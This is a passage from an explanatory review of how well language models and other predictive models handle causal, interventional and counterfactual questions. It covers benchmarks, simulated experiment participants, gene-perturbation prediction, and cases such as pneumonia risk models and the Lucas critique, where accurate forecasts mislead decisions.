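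*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar check to widely used graphs by giving a model part of a graph and asking for the rest. It concludes that the results cast doubt on existing benchmarks and that researchers need new ones that models cannot have seen. It also cites evidence that a model does not necessarily memorise everything in its training data. Whether a model memorises particular material depends partly on the model's size and on how often the material appears.

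### The same models at chance and at 80%

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's score can depend on the way researchers ask its questions. The paper's 1,200 questions are about chains of five to nine invented events, with names such as "Ziklo". A typical question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, and asks whether Y would occur without X. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

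With a plain prompt, most of the models in the 2025 study scored about 50%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. When a prompt asked for the steps of a causal analysis, GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the remaining errors were in working out the consequences rather than in reading the graph. Their own method makes a model go through abduction, action and prediction and then check its work. It reached about 90%.

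Two studies from 2026 give conflicting results for newer models. Clarke and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52%, even with reasoning. Wang, Du and colleagues report in *The Illusion of What If* that six leading models scored between 77% and 86% on the same test, with GPT-5.5 at 84%.

The prompts may explain the difference, since Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. The items are also open to interpretation. If two events "together cause" a third, a reader has to decide whether both are necessary. A model that consistently chose the wrong reading could score badly even if it could reason. The higher scores show that the models can usually give the expected answers, so the older failure no longer occurs under at least some conditions. But even a score of 80% on CounterBench is weak evidence of reasoning, because Clarke and colleagues' random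 forest reached 79% using only surface features.

Other interventional and counterfactual questions are still harder for models than for people. In *METER* (2026), accuracy was highest for finding causes in a text, lower for interventions and lowest for counterfactuals. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next answered 72.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly, and the ordinary version answered 66.3%. People answered 91.0% correctly, only about five points below their score for finding causes.

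### Finding a causal model in data

CLadder and CounterBench give the model the causal graph, but an analyst with a table of hospital records has to decide what the graph is and which variables to adjust for. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with CausalPitfalls, a set of 15 challenges based on common mistakes such as overlooking a confounder. Each challenge has five datasets of more than 500 rows and five versions of the question, each with fewer hints than the last. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

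Ten models answered either directly from the data or by writing code to analyse it. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 40.7% of the available points without code and 43.0% with it. Its score without code fell from 60.7% on the easiest versions to 17.8% on the hardest, while its score with code fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. GPT-4.1 gained much more from code, rising from 25.2% to 37.3% overall.

Answering directly was hard partly because it required arithmetic on hundreds of rows. The marking was also strict enough that a correct but short answer lost points. For full marks on Simpson's paradox, a model had to identify the confounder, describe the effect in each subgroup and explain why the overall figure was misleading. But removing the hints left the data unchanged, so the drop between versions shows that the models were much worse at noticing a confounder than at adjusting for one that someone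 had pointed out. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

Another test by Du and colleagues shows why familiar names help and how they can mislead. They gave models the same data on a drink's effect on health under two names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial under the first name and harmful under the second, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was wrong whenever the data showed harm.

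An analyst needs the column names because the numbers alone do not show which columns to adjust for. A good analyst uses the names to choose the causal graph and then estimates the size and direction of the effect from the data, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash infer the direction from the names.

### When the premise contradicts what the model knows

To answer a counterfactual question, a model must first keep to the question's premise. Wang and Liu (2026) tested this in *The Table Says Otherwise*, using tables about football. They copied the tables, swapped facts such as countries' capitals and players' citizenship in the copy, and asked 214 questions about each version. They prompted the models to use only the tables. The figures are the percentages of correct answers, first with the real facts and then with the altered ones.

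| Model | Lookup in one table | Lookup across tables | Reasoning across tables and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

The three newer models could read an altered fact from a table almost perfectly, but they did worse when they had to combine it with other facts. Wang and Liu found that in many of the changed answers, the model's explanation relied on real-world facts instead of those in the tables.

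Prior knowledge could cause the drop in two ways. It may mislead a model about the altered tables, and it may also help with the real ones by supplying an answer that the model failed to work out. A third copy of the tables, with invented countries and players, would separate these effects. Most of the models were small, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step. The test involves no causes or effects, so it measures only one of the abilities that counterfactual reasoning requires.

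Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, proposed a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The model is consistent if its first and third answers match, even if both are wrong. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were correct more often than they were consistent, while the reverse was generally true on CruxEval, which is about short computer programs.

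Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised GSM8K. But the consistency test also requires a model to invent a change and reverse it, and in one example Phi-4 failed because it reversed the change incorrectly. Such errors could lower the score even if the model had memorised nothing. A model can also pass by copying its first answer, which is still in its context when it gives the third. When the researchers trained models to be consistent, they had to stop training early to keep the models from learning to copy.

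Lin and colleagues illustrate their argument with the question about 6 being prime, which is harder to interpret than a question about a patient. A structural causal model specifies what stays the same when someone changes a patient's treatment, but no such model specifies which parts of arithmetic should still hold if 6 were prime. A "wrong" answer may therefore reflect a different choice about what to keep.

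### Open-ended what-if questions

Wang and colleagues tested leading models on questions that have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. They collected 220 questions about science, history and society, mostly from websites where people discuss such scenarios. GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways, and the score is the average. It breaks the answer into claims and checks whether the answer clearly supports each causal link between them. It also marks the answer against a list of requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

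GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3. The other three models scored between 52 and 55. Weak answers most often had a missing or unsupported causal step. Drifting from the premise was less common. It appeared in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models' weak answers.

The paper's title overstates these results, as does its subtitle, which refers to a "breakdown" of counterfactual reasoning. The researchers did not report how well people would do. For the first measure, they told GPT-5.4 to reject a link by default, and to reject any that needed outside knowledge, so an answer could lose points by leaving an obvious step unstated. It could also gain points for a clearly explained link that was false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure assesses how coherent an answer is, not whether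 it is true.

The ranking is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 5 did the marking, and human markers mostly agreed with GPT-5.4. But it closely matched a general index of model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the six models, so the test may mostly measure general ability. The same six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, where questions have a false premise but a definite short answer, so they do not generally fail when a premise is false.

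### What a high score licenses

A high score is evidence that a model can do the tested task under the test's conditions. A model that does well at recall is a useful reference for causes people have already written about. High scores on Corr2Cause are evidence that a model can follow the logic of causal discovery when given exact statements about which variables are independent. With real data, independence can only be estimated.

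The CLadder results support trusting reasoning models with many routine calculations when they are given the right graph and numbers, though the doubts about shortcuts still apply. If a doctor gave such a model the causal graph and the hospital's recovery rates by severity, it would probably get the drug's effect right. If she gave it only the overall rates, the best response would be to ask how the hospital chose whom to treat. CLadder cannot show whether a model would do this, because its questions include all the information needed and accept only yes or no as an answer.

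These tests also cannot show that a supplied graph is true. Checking a model's answers against experiments whose results it had no access to would test both the calculation and the assumptions behind it.

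## Predicting the results of real experiments on people and cells

Social scientists often assign people at random to read different messages and then compare their answers. Researchers can check a language model's predictions against the results of such experiments, including some published after the model's training cutoff.

### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest positive result comes from a study that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 a description of a person, the message that one group in an experiment had read, and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary people in each condition. The predicted treatment effect was the difference between the average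 answers in two conditions.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation was also high for studies not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain it. The economist Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

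An earlier, smaller study reached a similar conclusion. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

These are mostly correct answers to interventional queries about new experiments. They are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because GPT-4's training text contains reports of many earlier experiments. The task also suits a language model unusually well, because the treatment in a survey experiment is a piece of text and the outcome is an answer to a question. The researchers could put the same text that participants read into the prompt.

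GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. According to Bickley, its estimates were about twice the real ones. A correlation does not reveal this error. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a perfect correlation with the truth. Its ranking is useful for choosing a message, but its estimates would mislead someone deciding whether any of the messages is worth its cost.

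Halving every prediction would make some of them worse, because models can also underestimate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports this error for news headlines. Its researchers used a public archive of real tests and asked GPT-4o mini how often a typical reader would click on each of two versions of a headline. The predicted differences recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, and halving them would have left about 20%. Finding the right correction therefore requires some human results from the same kind of experiment.

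Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions within one large study. The correlations across these 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The correlations may have been lower because the interventions in a megastudy often have the same aim and similar effects, which makes them hard to rank.

### Predicting what field experiments found

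Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they find a job or give to charity. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to extract a description of each experiment and a total of 1,261 conclusions. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote a version with the effect reversed and a version that said there was no relationship. An OpenAI GPT model then read the description and picked one of the three versions.

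The model picked the real conclusion 78% of the time. Random guessing would get 33%, but that is probably too low a standard. Published papers usually report that something had an effect, so a model that never chose "no relationship" and guessed between the other two options would get about half right. Many of the papers had been public for years, so the model may have memorized some of the results. The test covered only the direction of effects, and Chen and colleagues removed the exact figures from 86 conclusions.

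The model's errors were consistent. When the researchers repeated each question, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore not correct most of its mistakes. The model had particular difficulty with experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

A test built from published findings also gives little evidence about what a model predicts for interventions that have no effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. The simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to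 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Those are the highest figures across several models. Suppose one model had both rates, and a researcher used it to screen 100 ideas, of which 20 work. The screening would keep about 16 of the 20 ideas that work and 66 of the 80 that don't. About one in five of the ideas kept would work, the same proportion as before the screening. The 81% alone therefore does not show that the model can distinguish effective interventions from ineffective ones.

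### How realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Researchers often check simulated participants by comparing their answers with those of real people, because they can do this without running an experiment. A treatment effect, however, is a difference between two averages, and the error in it depends on how the errors in those averages compare:

error in the effect = (error in the treated average) − (error in the untreated average)

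Suppose a message raises people's average support for a policy from 60 to 62 on a 100-point scale.

| | Average without the message | Average with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Model A | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Model B | 61 | 60 | −1 |

Model B's averages are both within 2 points of the real ones, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong. Model A's averages are both 10 points too high, so the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other, and it gets the effect right. A researcher who compared only the averages with the real ones would choose model B.

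Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of error on the same simulated answers. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was counted as the number of trees (up to eight) that participants earned by doing an environmental task. Li and Ji converted all three outcomes to a 100-point scale. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant from a profile that included age, education and political views. The prompt also contained the text of the intervention if the participant had received one.

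| | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

On average, the language models' errors were 1.07 times those of the regressions for answers and 2.10 times for effects. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to human data from each condition, including the treated ones. This gave the regressions an advantage, but it also means they could not have forecast an experiment that nobody had run. With the basic prompt, the language models had to predict the effects without such data. The comparison therefore shows that two methods can predict answers about equally well and still differ greatly on effects, but it does not show that regression is a better forecaster.

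Some of the error also comes from the human data, which included only about 80 people per condition in each country. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone gives each measured effect a standard error of 25 × √(2/80), or about 4 points.

A prompt that better reproduces the answers of untreated people can make a model worse at predicting an intervention's effects. Li and Ji chose among prompts as someone would have to before running an experiment, by checking which ones best reproduced untreated people's answers. The most realistic prompt included real answers from six similar people, but it increased the error in the predicted effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The error increased even though the prompt contained data from the intervention, since the six examples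 came from the same condition as the person being simulated.

With another prompt, the models first inferred a person's values and beliefs, then predicted the answers from those. This did not consistently make the answers more realistic, but it reduced the error in the predicted effects in 8 of the 9 combinations, to an overall average of 5.4 to 5.8 points. Realism was also a poor guide to where a model could be trusted, since the correlation across countries between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji again found no consistent relationship in two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people in total.

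### Why the simulations miss

Li and Ji's main explanation is that the models infer what people do from what people think. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with earning trees. In GPT's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue for the opposite side, GPT's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern.

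This can only be part of the explanation, because the prompt that led GPT to exaggerate the link between belief and action the most also produced the most accurate predictions of the effects overall. Telling GPT to judge attitudes and actions independently made its predictions about action worse for all three interventions.

A change in the prompt may also alter more than the treatment. Li and Ji warn that the simulated treated and untreated groups stop being comparable if the model fills in missing background differently for each. One intervention asked people to write a letter to future generations. In ordinary life, people who write such letters already care about the climate. A model may therefore treat the letter as evidence that the writer was more concerned to begin with, although in the experiment chance decided who wrote one. This error would fit Li and Ji's finding that the models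 did better on interventions about social norms, which are largely explicit in the text, than on those that asked people to imagine or experience something.

Even the realism of the answers may not carry over to new material. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less closely, and the size of the drop varied between models. A good match on published scenarios may therefore depend partly on their exact wording.

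Average answers can also hide errors about particular groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. The finding concerns opinions rather than effects, but it is a reason for caution when a simulation suggests that a message will work on one group and fail with another.

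### Stating a result and reproducing it

A model can predict an experiment's result by simulating the participants, as in the *Nature* study, or by predicting the result directly. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Bias Cascade* using REFLEX, a set of 30 tasks based on classic studies in economics, politics, social psychology and related fields. Each task is to predict how a group's behaviour changes when an experimenter changes one factor. In Pearl's terms this is an interventional query, although the researchers call the tasks counterfactual.

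In the first part of the test, a model predicts the direction of the effect from a description of the study. In the second, copies of the model play the participants over several rounds. Each copy has a personality profile based on real survey data and sees only what a participant in its position would see. The researchers compute the effect from the copies' actions, such as contributions to a shared fund or votes. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so a perfect model gets 1 and random guessing averages 0. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

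| Model | Stated: right / reversed | Score | Simulated: right / reversed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92% / 7% | 0.847 | 66% / 21% | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% / 7% | 0.800 | 59% / 29% | 0.293 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% / 13% | 0.707 | 55% / 29% | 0.260 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 81% / 17% | 0.647 | 53% / 27% | 0.260 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76% / 23% | 0.533 | 49% / 35% | 0.140 |

All eight models did better at stating the effect than at reproducing it in simulation. Giving GLM-5.3 its own stated answer before the simulation raised its simulation score only to 0.520, a change small enough to be due to chance.

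Zheng and colleagues construct two examples in which a simulation describes individuals correctly but gets the effect of an intervention wrong. In the first, an intervention raises the probability that a person believes cooperation is worthwhile, from 25% to 75%. The simulated people have exactly the same beliefs as the real ones. Real people cooperate only if they believe it is worthwhile, so cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. The simulated people always cooperate, perhaps because their training made them agreeable, so the intervention doesn't change their behavior.

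In the second example, the simulation matches even how often people choose each action. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices agree. The first person always repeats their choice. Normally the second person does too, so they agree half of the time. The intervention lets the second person see the first person's choice before choosing again. A real person copies it, so the pair always agrees, while a simulated person chooses the opposite, so the pair never agrees. Each individual, real or simulated, chooses 1 half of the time in every round, with or without the intervention. Comparing individual choices would therefore show no difference between people and simulation, although the intervention raises the success rate by 50 percentage points for real people and lowers it by 50 in the simulation.

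The results by subject fit this account. On social psychology tasks, the models scored an average of 0.521 when stating and 0.508 when simulating. On tasks about networks and communication, they scored 0.596 when stating and 0.011 when simulating. Simulations also did worse when there were more steps between the intervention and the outcome. However, this is a correlation across 30 tasks, and tasks with more steps may be harder for other reasons. The *Nature* study's simulated people answered questions without interacting, so errors had less chance to build up, which may be part of why simulation worked better there.

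REFLEX probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Its tasks come from classic studies described in textbooks, so a model may give the right direction because it has memorized the finding. The scoring also counts any difference between conditions as an effect, however small, so a simulated effect close to zero will come out reversed about half the time by chance.

The simulation scores also depend heavily on wording. Across paraphrases of the instruction that assigned GLM-5.3 its role, the model's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593, a spread almost as large as the gap between stating and simulating. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

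A model trained on the literature on cooperation can learn the causal fact that punishment increases contributions without being able to accurately simulate how a group of people behaves when facing punishment. This is a problem for the view that a language model answers questions about people by simulating them faithfully.

### Correcting predictions with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways to use simulated participants. A researcher can check that they resemble people in one setting and then rely on them in another, use them to decide which experiments to run on people, or combine their responses statistically with human data. Hullman and colleagues consider the first approach unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, because a model that matches people well in one setting may still make systematic errors in another.

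The third approach is called statistical calibration. In one common form, a researcher runs the experiment on a modest number of people, has the model predict their answers too, and uses the differences to correct a much larger set of predictions. For each condition,

corrected average = (average prediction in the large set) + (average human answer − average prediction for the same people)

Suppose 200 people in each condition take part, and the model also predicts answers for 10,000 others.

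| | Large set, predicted | 200 people, actual | Same 200, predicted | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| Treated | 71.5 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 63.5 |

The model's predictions alone give an effect of 0.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 2.5 points. If the 200 people are a random sample from the population that the large set represents, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A bad model still makes the estimate less precise, unless the researcher gives its predictions less weight.

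What the model contributes is precision. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual answers within a condition, then with a very large set of predictions and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of

1 − r²

With r = 0.5, an experiment needs 25% fewer people for the same precision, and with r = 0.3 only 9% fewer. This r measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another, whereas the 0.85 from the survey experiments measured how well GPT-4 distinguished one treatment effect from another. A model that predicted every average effect perfectly but predicted the same outcome for everyone in a condition would not reduce the number of people needed.

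Calibration therefore needs realistic individual answers, even though such answers are a poor guide to whether a model predicts effects correctly. The information about the intervention comes from the people who received it, so the method cannot replace an experiment that nobody has run. Hullman and colleagues add that its assumptions need careful justification and that the savings may be modest, because human behaviour varies so much. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) worked out when several methods of this kind improve precision. They also released software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions.

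### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

Models of cells usually start from less helpful data than language models, which can draw on written reports of experiments on people. Biologists have measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of tens of millions of cells, most of which nobody had altered. scGPT, one of the best-known models of cells, learned from about 33 million unaltered human cells by predicting the activity of some genes from that of others. This task is closely related to next-token prediction, and the data are observational as well as passive.

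Experimenters can also use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down and see how other genes respond. This comes close to physically carrying out Pearl's do-operator, so predicting the results of these experiments is a good test of whether learning from undisturbed cells provides interventional knowledge.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders ran this test in a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared five pretrained models, including scGPT and scFoundation, and two other neural networks with very simple methods. The researchers first trained all of the models further on part of the experimental results, so the models had seen interventional data before the test.

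One dataset covered 100 genes that experimenters had turned up one at a time and 124 pairs that they had turned up together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor just adds the two separate effects on each gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale:

predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

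This formula uses no data on pairs, but it had a lower error than all seven models. The models were also no better than a forecast of no change at identifying pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects. Finding such pairs is the main reason for running these experiments.

The second test covered genes that no training experiment had altered. It compared the neural networks with a simple linear model and a method that always predicts the average result of the training experiments. None of the networks consistently beat these two methods.

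To test what pretraining had contributed, the researchers gave the linear model the numerical representations of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned. These representations, learned from undisturbed cells, helped only slightly more than random numbers, so millions of observations added little to the data from a few hundred interventions. The best predictions came from representations learned from other gene-altering interventions, even though these were done on a different type of cell.

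The causal hierarchy theorem makes this result unsurprising but does not imply it. A model could in principle learn a lot from combining observations with some experiments, so the failure may be partly due to the design of these models.

Some researchers think the scoring is also partly responsible. Altering one gene often has little effect on most others, so an error averaged over a thousand genes barely improves when a model correctly predicts the few that respond. Miller and colleagues argued this in a 2025 reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They found that neural networks beat methods such as predicting the average when the measure is sensitive to real differences between experiments. The dispute resembles the one over simulated participants, where a measure of how closely the answers match can miss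 the intervention's effect.

Another response has been to train models on far more experiments. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on data from more than 100 million cells in altered conditions and nearly 170 million undisturbed ones. Its developers reported that it predicted how a cell would respond to a drug or a genetic change better than simple baselines did. Because State's training data included many interventions, its success supports the value of interventional data but does not show that observing undisturbed cells would have been enough.

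## Forecasts read as advice

People often want a forecast because they have a decision to make. But the data behind a forecast usually include the results of earlier decisions, so the forecast can be accurate and still lead to the wrong choice.

### Stopping a drug that works

At the hospital where doctors give a helpful drug mostly to severe patients, 64% of all patients now recover. A model trained on the hospital's treatment and outcome records forecasts 58% recovery with the drug and 70% without it. Managers who read these figures as advice will stop the drug and expect the recovery rate to rise to 70%. Instead it will fall to 55%, because the 70% forecast held only while doctors were treating most of the severe cases. Giving the drug to everyone would have raised the rate to 70%.

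A model retrained on the new records will forecast 55% and be accurate again. The mistake can't be detected from those records, because they contain no treated patients to compare with the untreated ones. Adding the old records doesn't help much. After one year without the drug, the combined records show 900 recoveries among 1,500 untreated patients, or 60%, which is still higher than the 58% for treated patients.

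The managers would notice that recovery had fallen. If they were sure nothing else had changed, they could work out that the drug had helped. The hospital lost 90 recoveries by withdrawing it from the 500 patients who would have received it, which implies a benefit of 18 percentage points for them. But the records don't list severity, so someone who trusted the model could attribute the fall to a year with more severe cases, and nobody could rule that out from the records.

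### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one system learned a set of readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for other patients.

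The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a 2017 talk by Caruana, adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing problems and seek help sooner.

The data described patients' histories, examinations and test results, but not the care they later received. A model trained on such data therefore estimates the risk under the usual care.

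A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, which may be far higher than the forecast. If the hospital used the forecast to decide, it would withhold the care that made the forecast correct.

Ordinary testing would not expose this problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate.

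Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because doctors treated them aggressively. With logistic regression, they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

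Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people can still read, using data on 14,199 patients. It learned the same asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns too. A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but recognising the asthma rule as dangerous required medical knowledge from outside the data. Deleting the rule only partly fixes the problem, because the model then treats asthma as irrelevant and still doesn't estimate the risk asthma patients would face without intensive care.

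### Policies that people have adapted to

The hospital's drug works equally well whatever rule the doctors follow. Economic policies are harder to evaluate because people may change their behaviour when the rule changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting therefore doesn't show whether it can evaluate a new policy.

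One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. It produces more when prices rise faster than it expected:

output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect the usual 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these data will forecast well, and may conclude that keeping inflation at 4% would keep output 1% above trend. But once people expect 4%, the difference in brackets is zero and output returns to trend.

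The slope s can also change. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two are equal and a new policy triples σ², the slope halves, because firms learn that when their own price rises, it is usually only because all prices have risen.

The error can also make a policy look too weak. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect had assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent. But a temporary credit gives them a reason to buy before it ends. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would have an effect about 4.5 times as large as those estimates implied. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

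Recording more variables would have helped at the hospital, but the economist also needs to know how people form expectations and how their decisions depend on them. Lucas thought that economists could learn to forecast the effects of rules that governments announce and people understand, but not those of a series of unannounced decisions. Even this may be too optimistic. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's critique also applies to his own method. One reason it might is that people who expect governments to change their rules now and then will already have allowed for this under the old rule.

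### Sequence models of illness

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (*Nature*, 2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. Their model, Delphi-2M, takes a person's past diagnoses, with the age at each, and predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and when. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its average AUC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. For most diseases, it was about as accurate as models built for that disease alone, or better.

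Delphi-2M can also generate possible future histories, and the simulated differences between heavier and lighter smokers matched the real ones. But smokers differ from other people in many ways besides smoking, and the model has learned the total difference. Changing "smoker" to "never smoker" in a person's record and generating new histories therefore would not isolate the benefit of never having smoked. Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the relationships the model has learned as causes that people could use to change their future health.

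The asthma problem could easily recur with Delphi-2M. Its inputs are diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use, with no record of treatment. If a diagnosis usually leads to effective care, the model may predict a lower risk for people with that diagnosis than they would face without the care. The researchers list prescriptions among the data they could add later.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from how its data were assembled. Some participants' hospital records were missing, so one hospital diagnosis shows that a person's other hospital diagnoses would also have been recorded. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicts rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already have another hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but some comes from the missing records, and no treatment could change that part.

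A 2026 study, *Modeling Diabetes Risk and Progression With Public Health Data*, simulated changes such as losing weight and quitting smoking. The researchers describe results such as "98 fewer diabetes cases" as predictions, not treatment effects. They assume that the associations in the data would stay the same if people actually made the changes, and the same assumption failed at the hospital.

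### Asking what a borrower would have done

In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, a manuscript posted online in August 2026, Yang (2024) used GPT-3.5 to advise on interest rates. The data came from about 894,000 loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. For each loan in the test set, Yang gave the model the borrower's details, the original interest rate and the outcome, then asked what would have happened at a different rate. One borrower had repaid a loan at 14.99% in 36 months. GPT-3.5 predicted that at 13.08% the borrower would have repaid it in 22 months.

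This is a counterfactual query in Pearl's sense, and Yang acknowledges that nobody can check the answers directly. The study offers two kinds of indirect evidence.

Yang first tested how well GPT-3.5 predicted returns at the original rates. Its predictions explained 2.8% of the variation when the prompt included another model's predictions and 2.0% when it didn't. A standard machine-learning method explained 3.5%. Yang describes this kind of accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. It may not be necessary for getting average effects right, since a trial can measure an average effect without predicting any individual's outcome. It is also weak evidence of accuracy at new rates. Lenders generally charge riskier borrowers more, so a model could predict defaults from the interest rate even if the rate had no effect on defaults.

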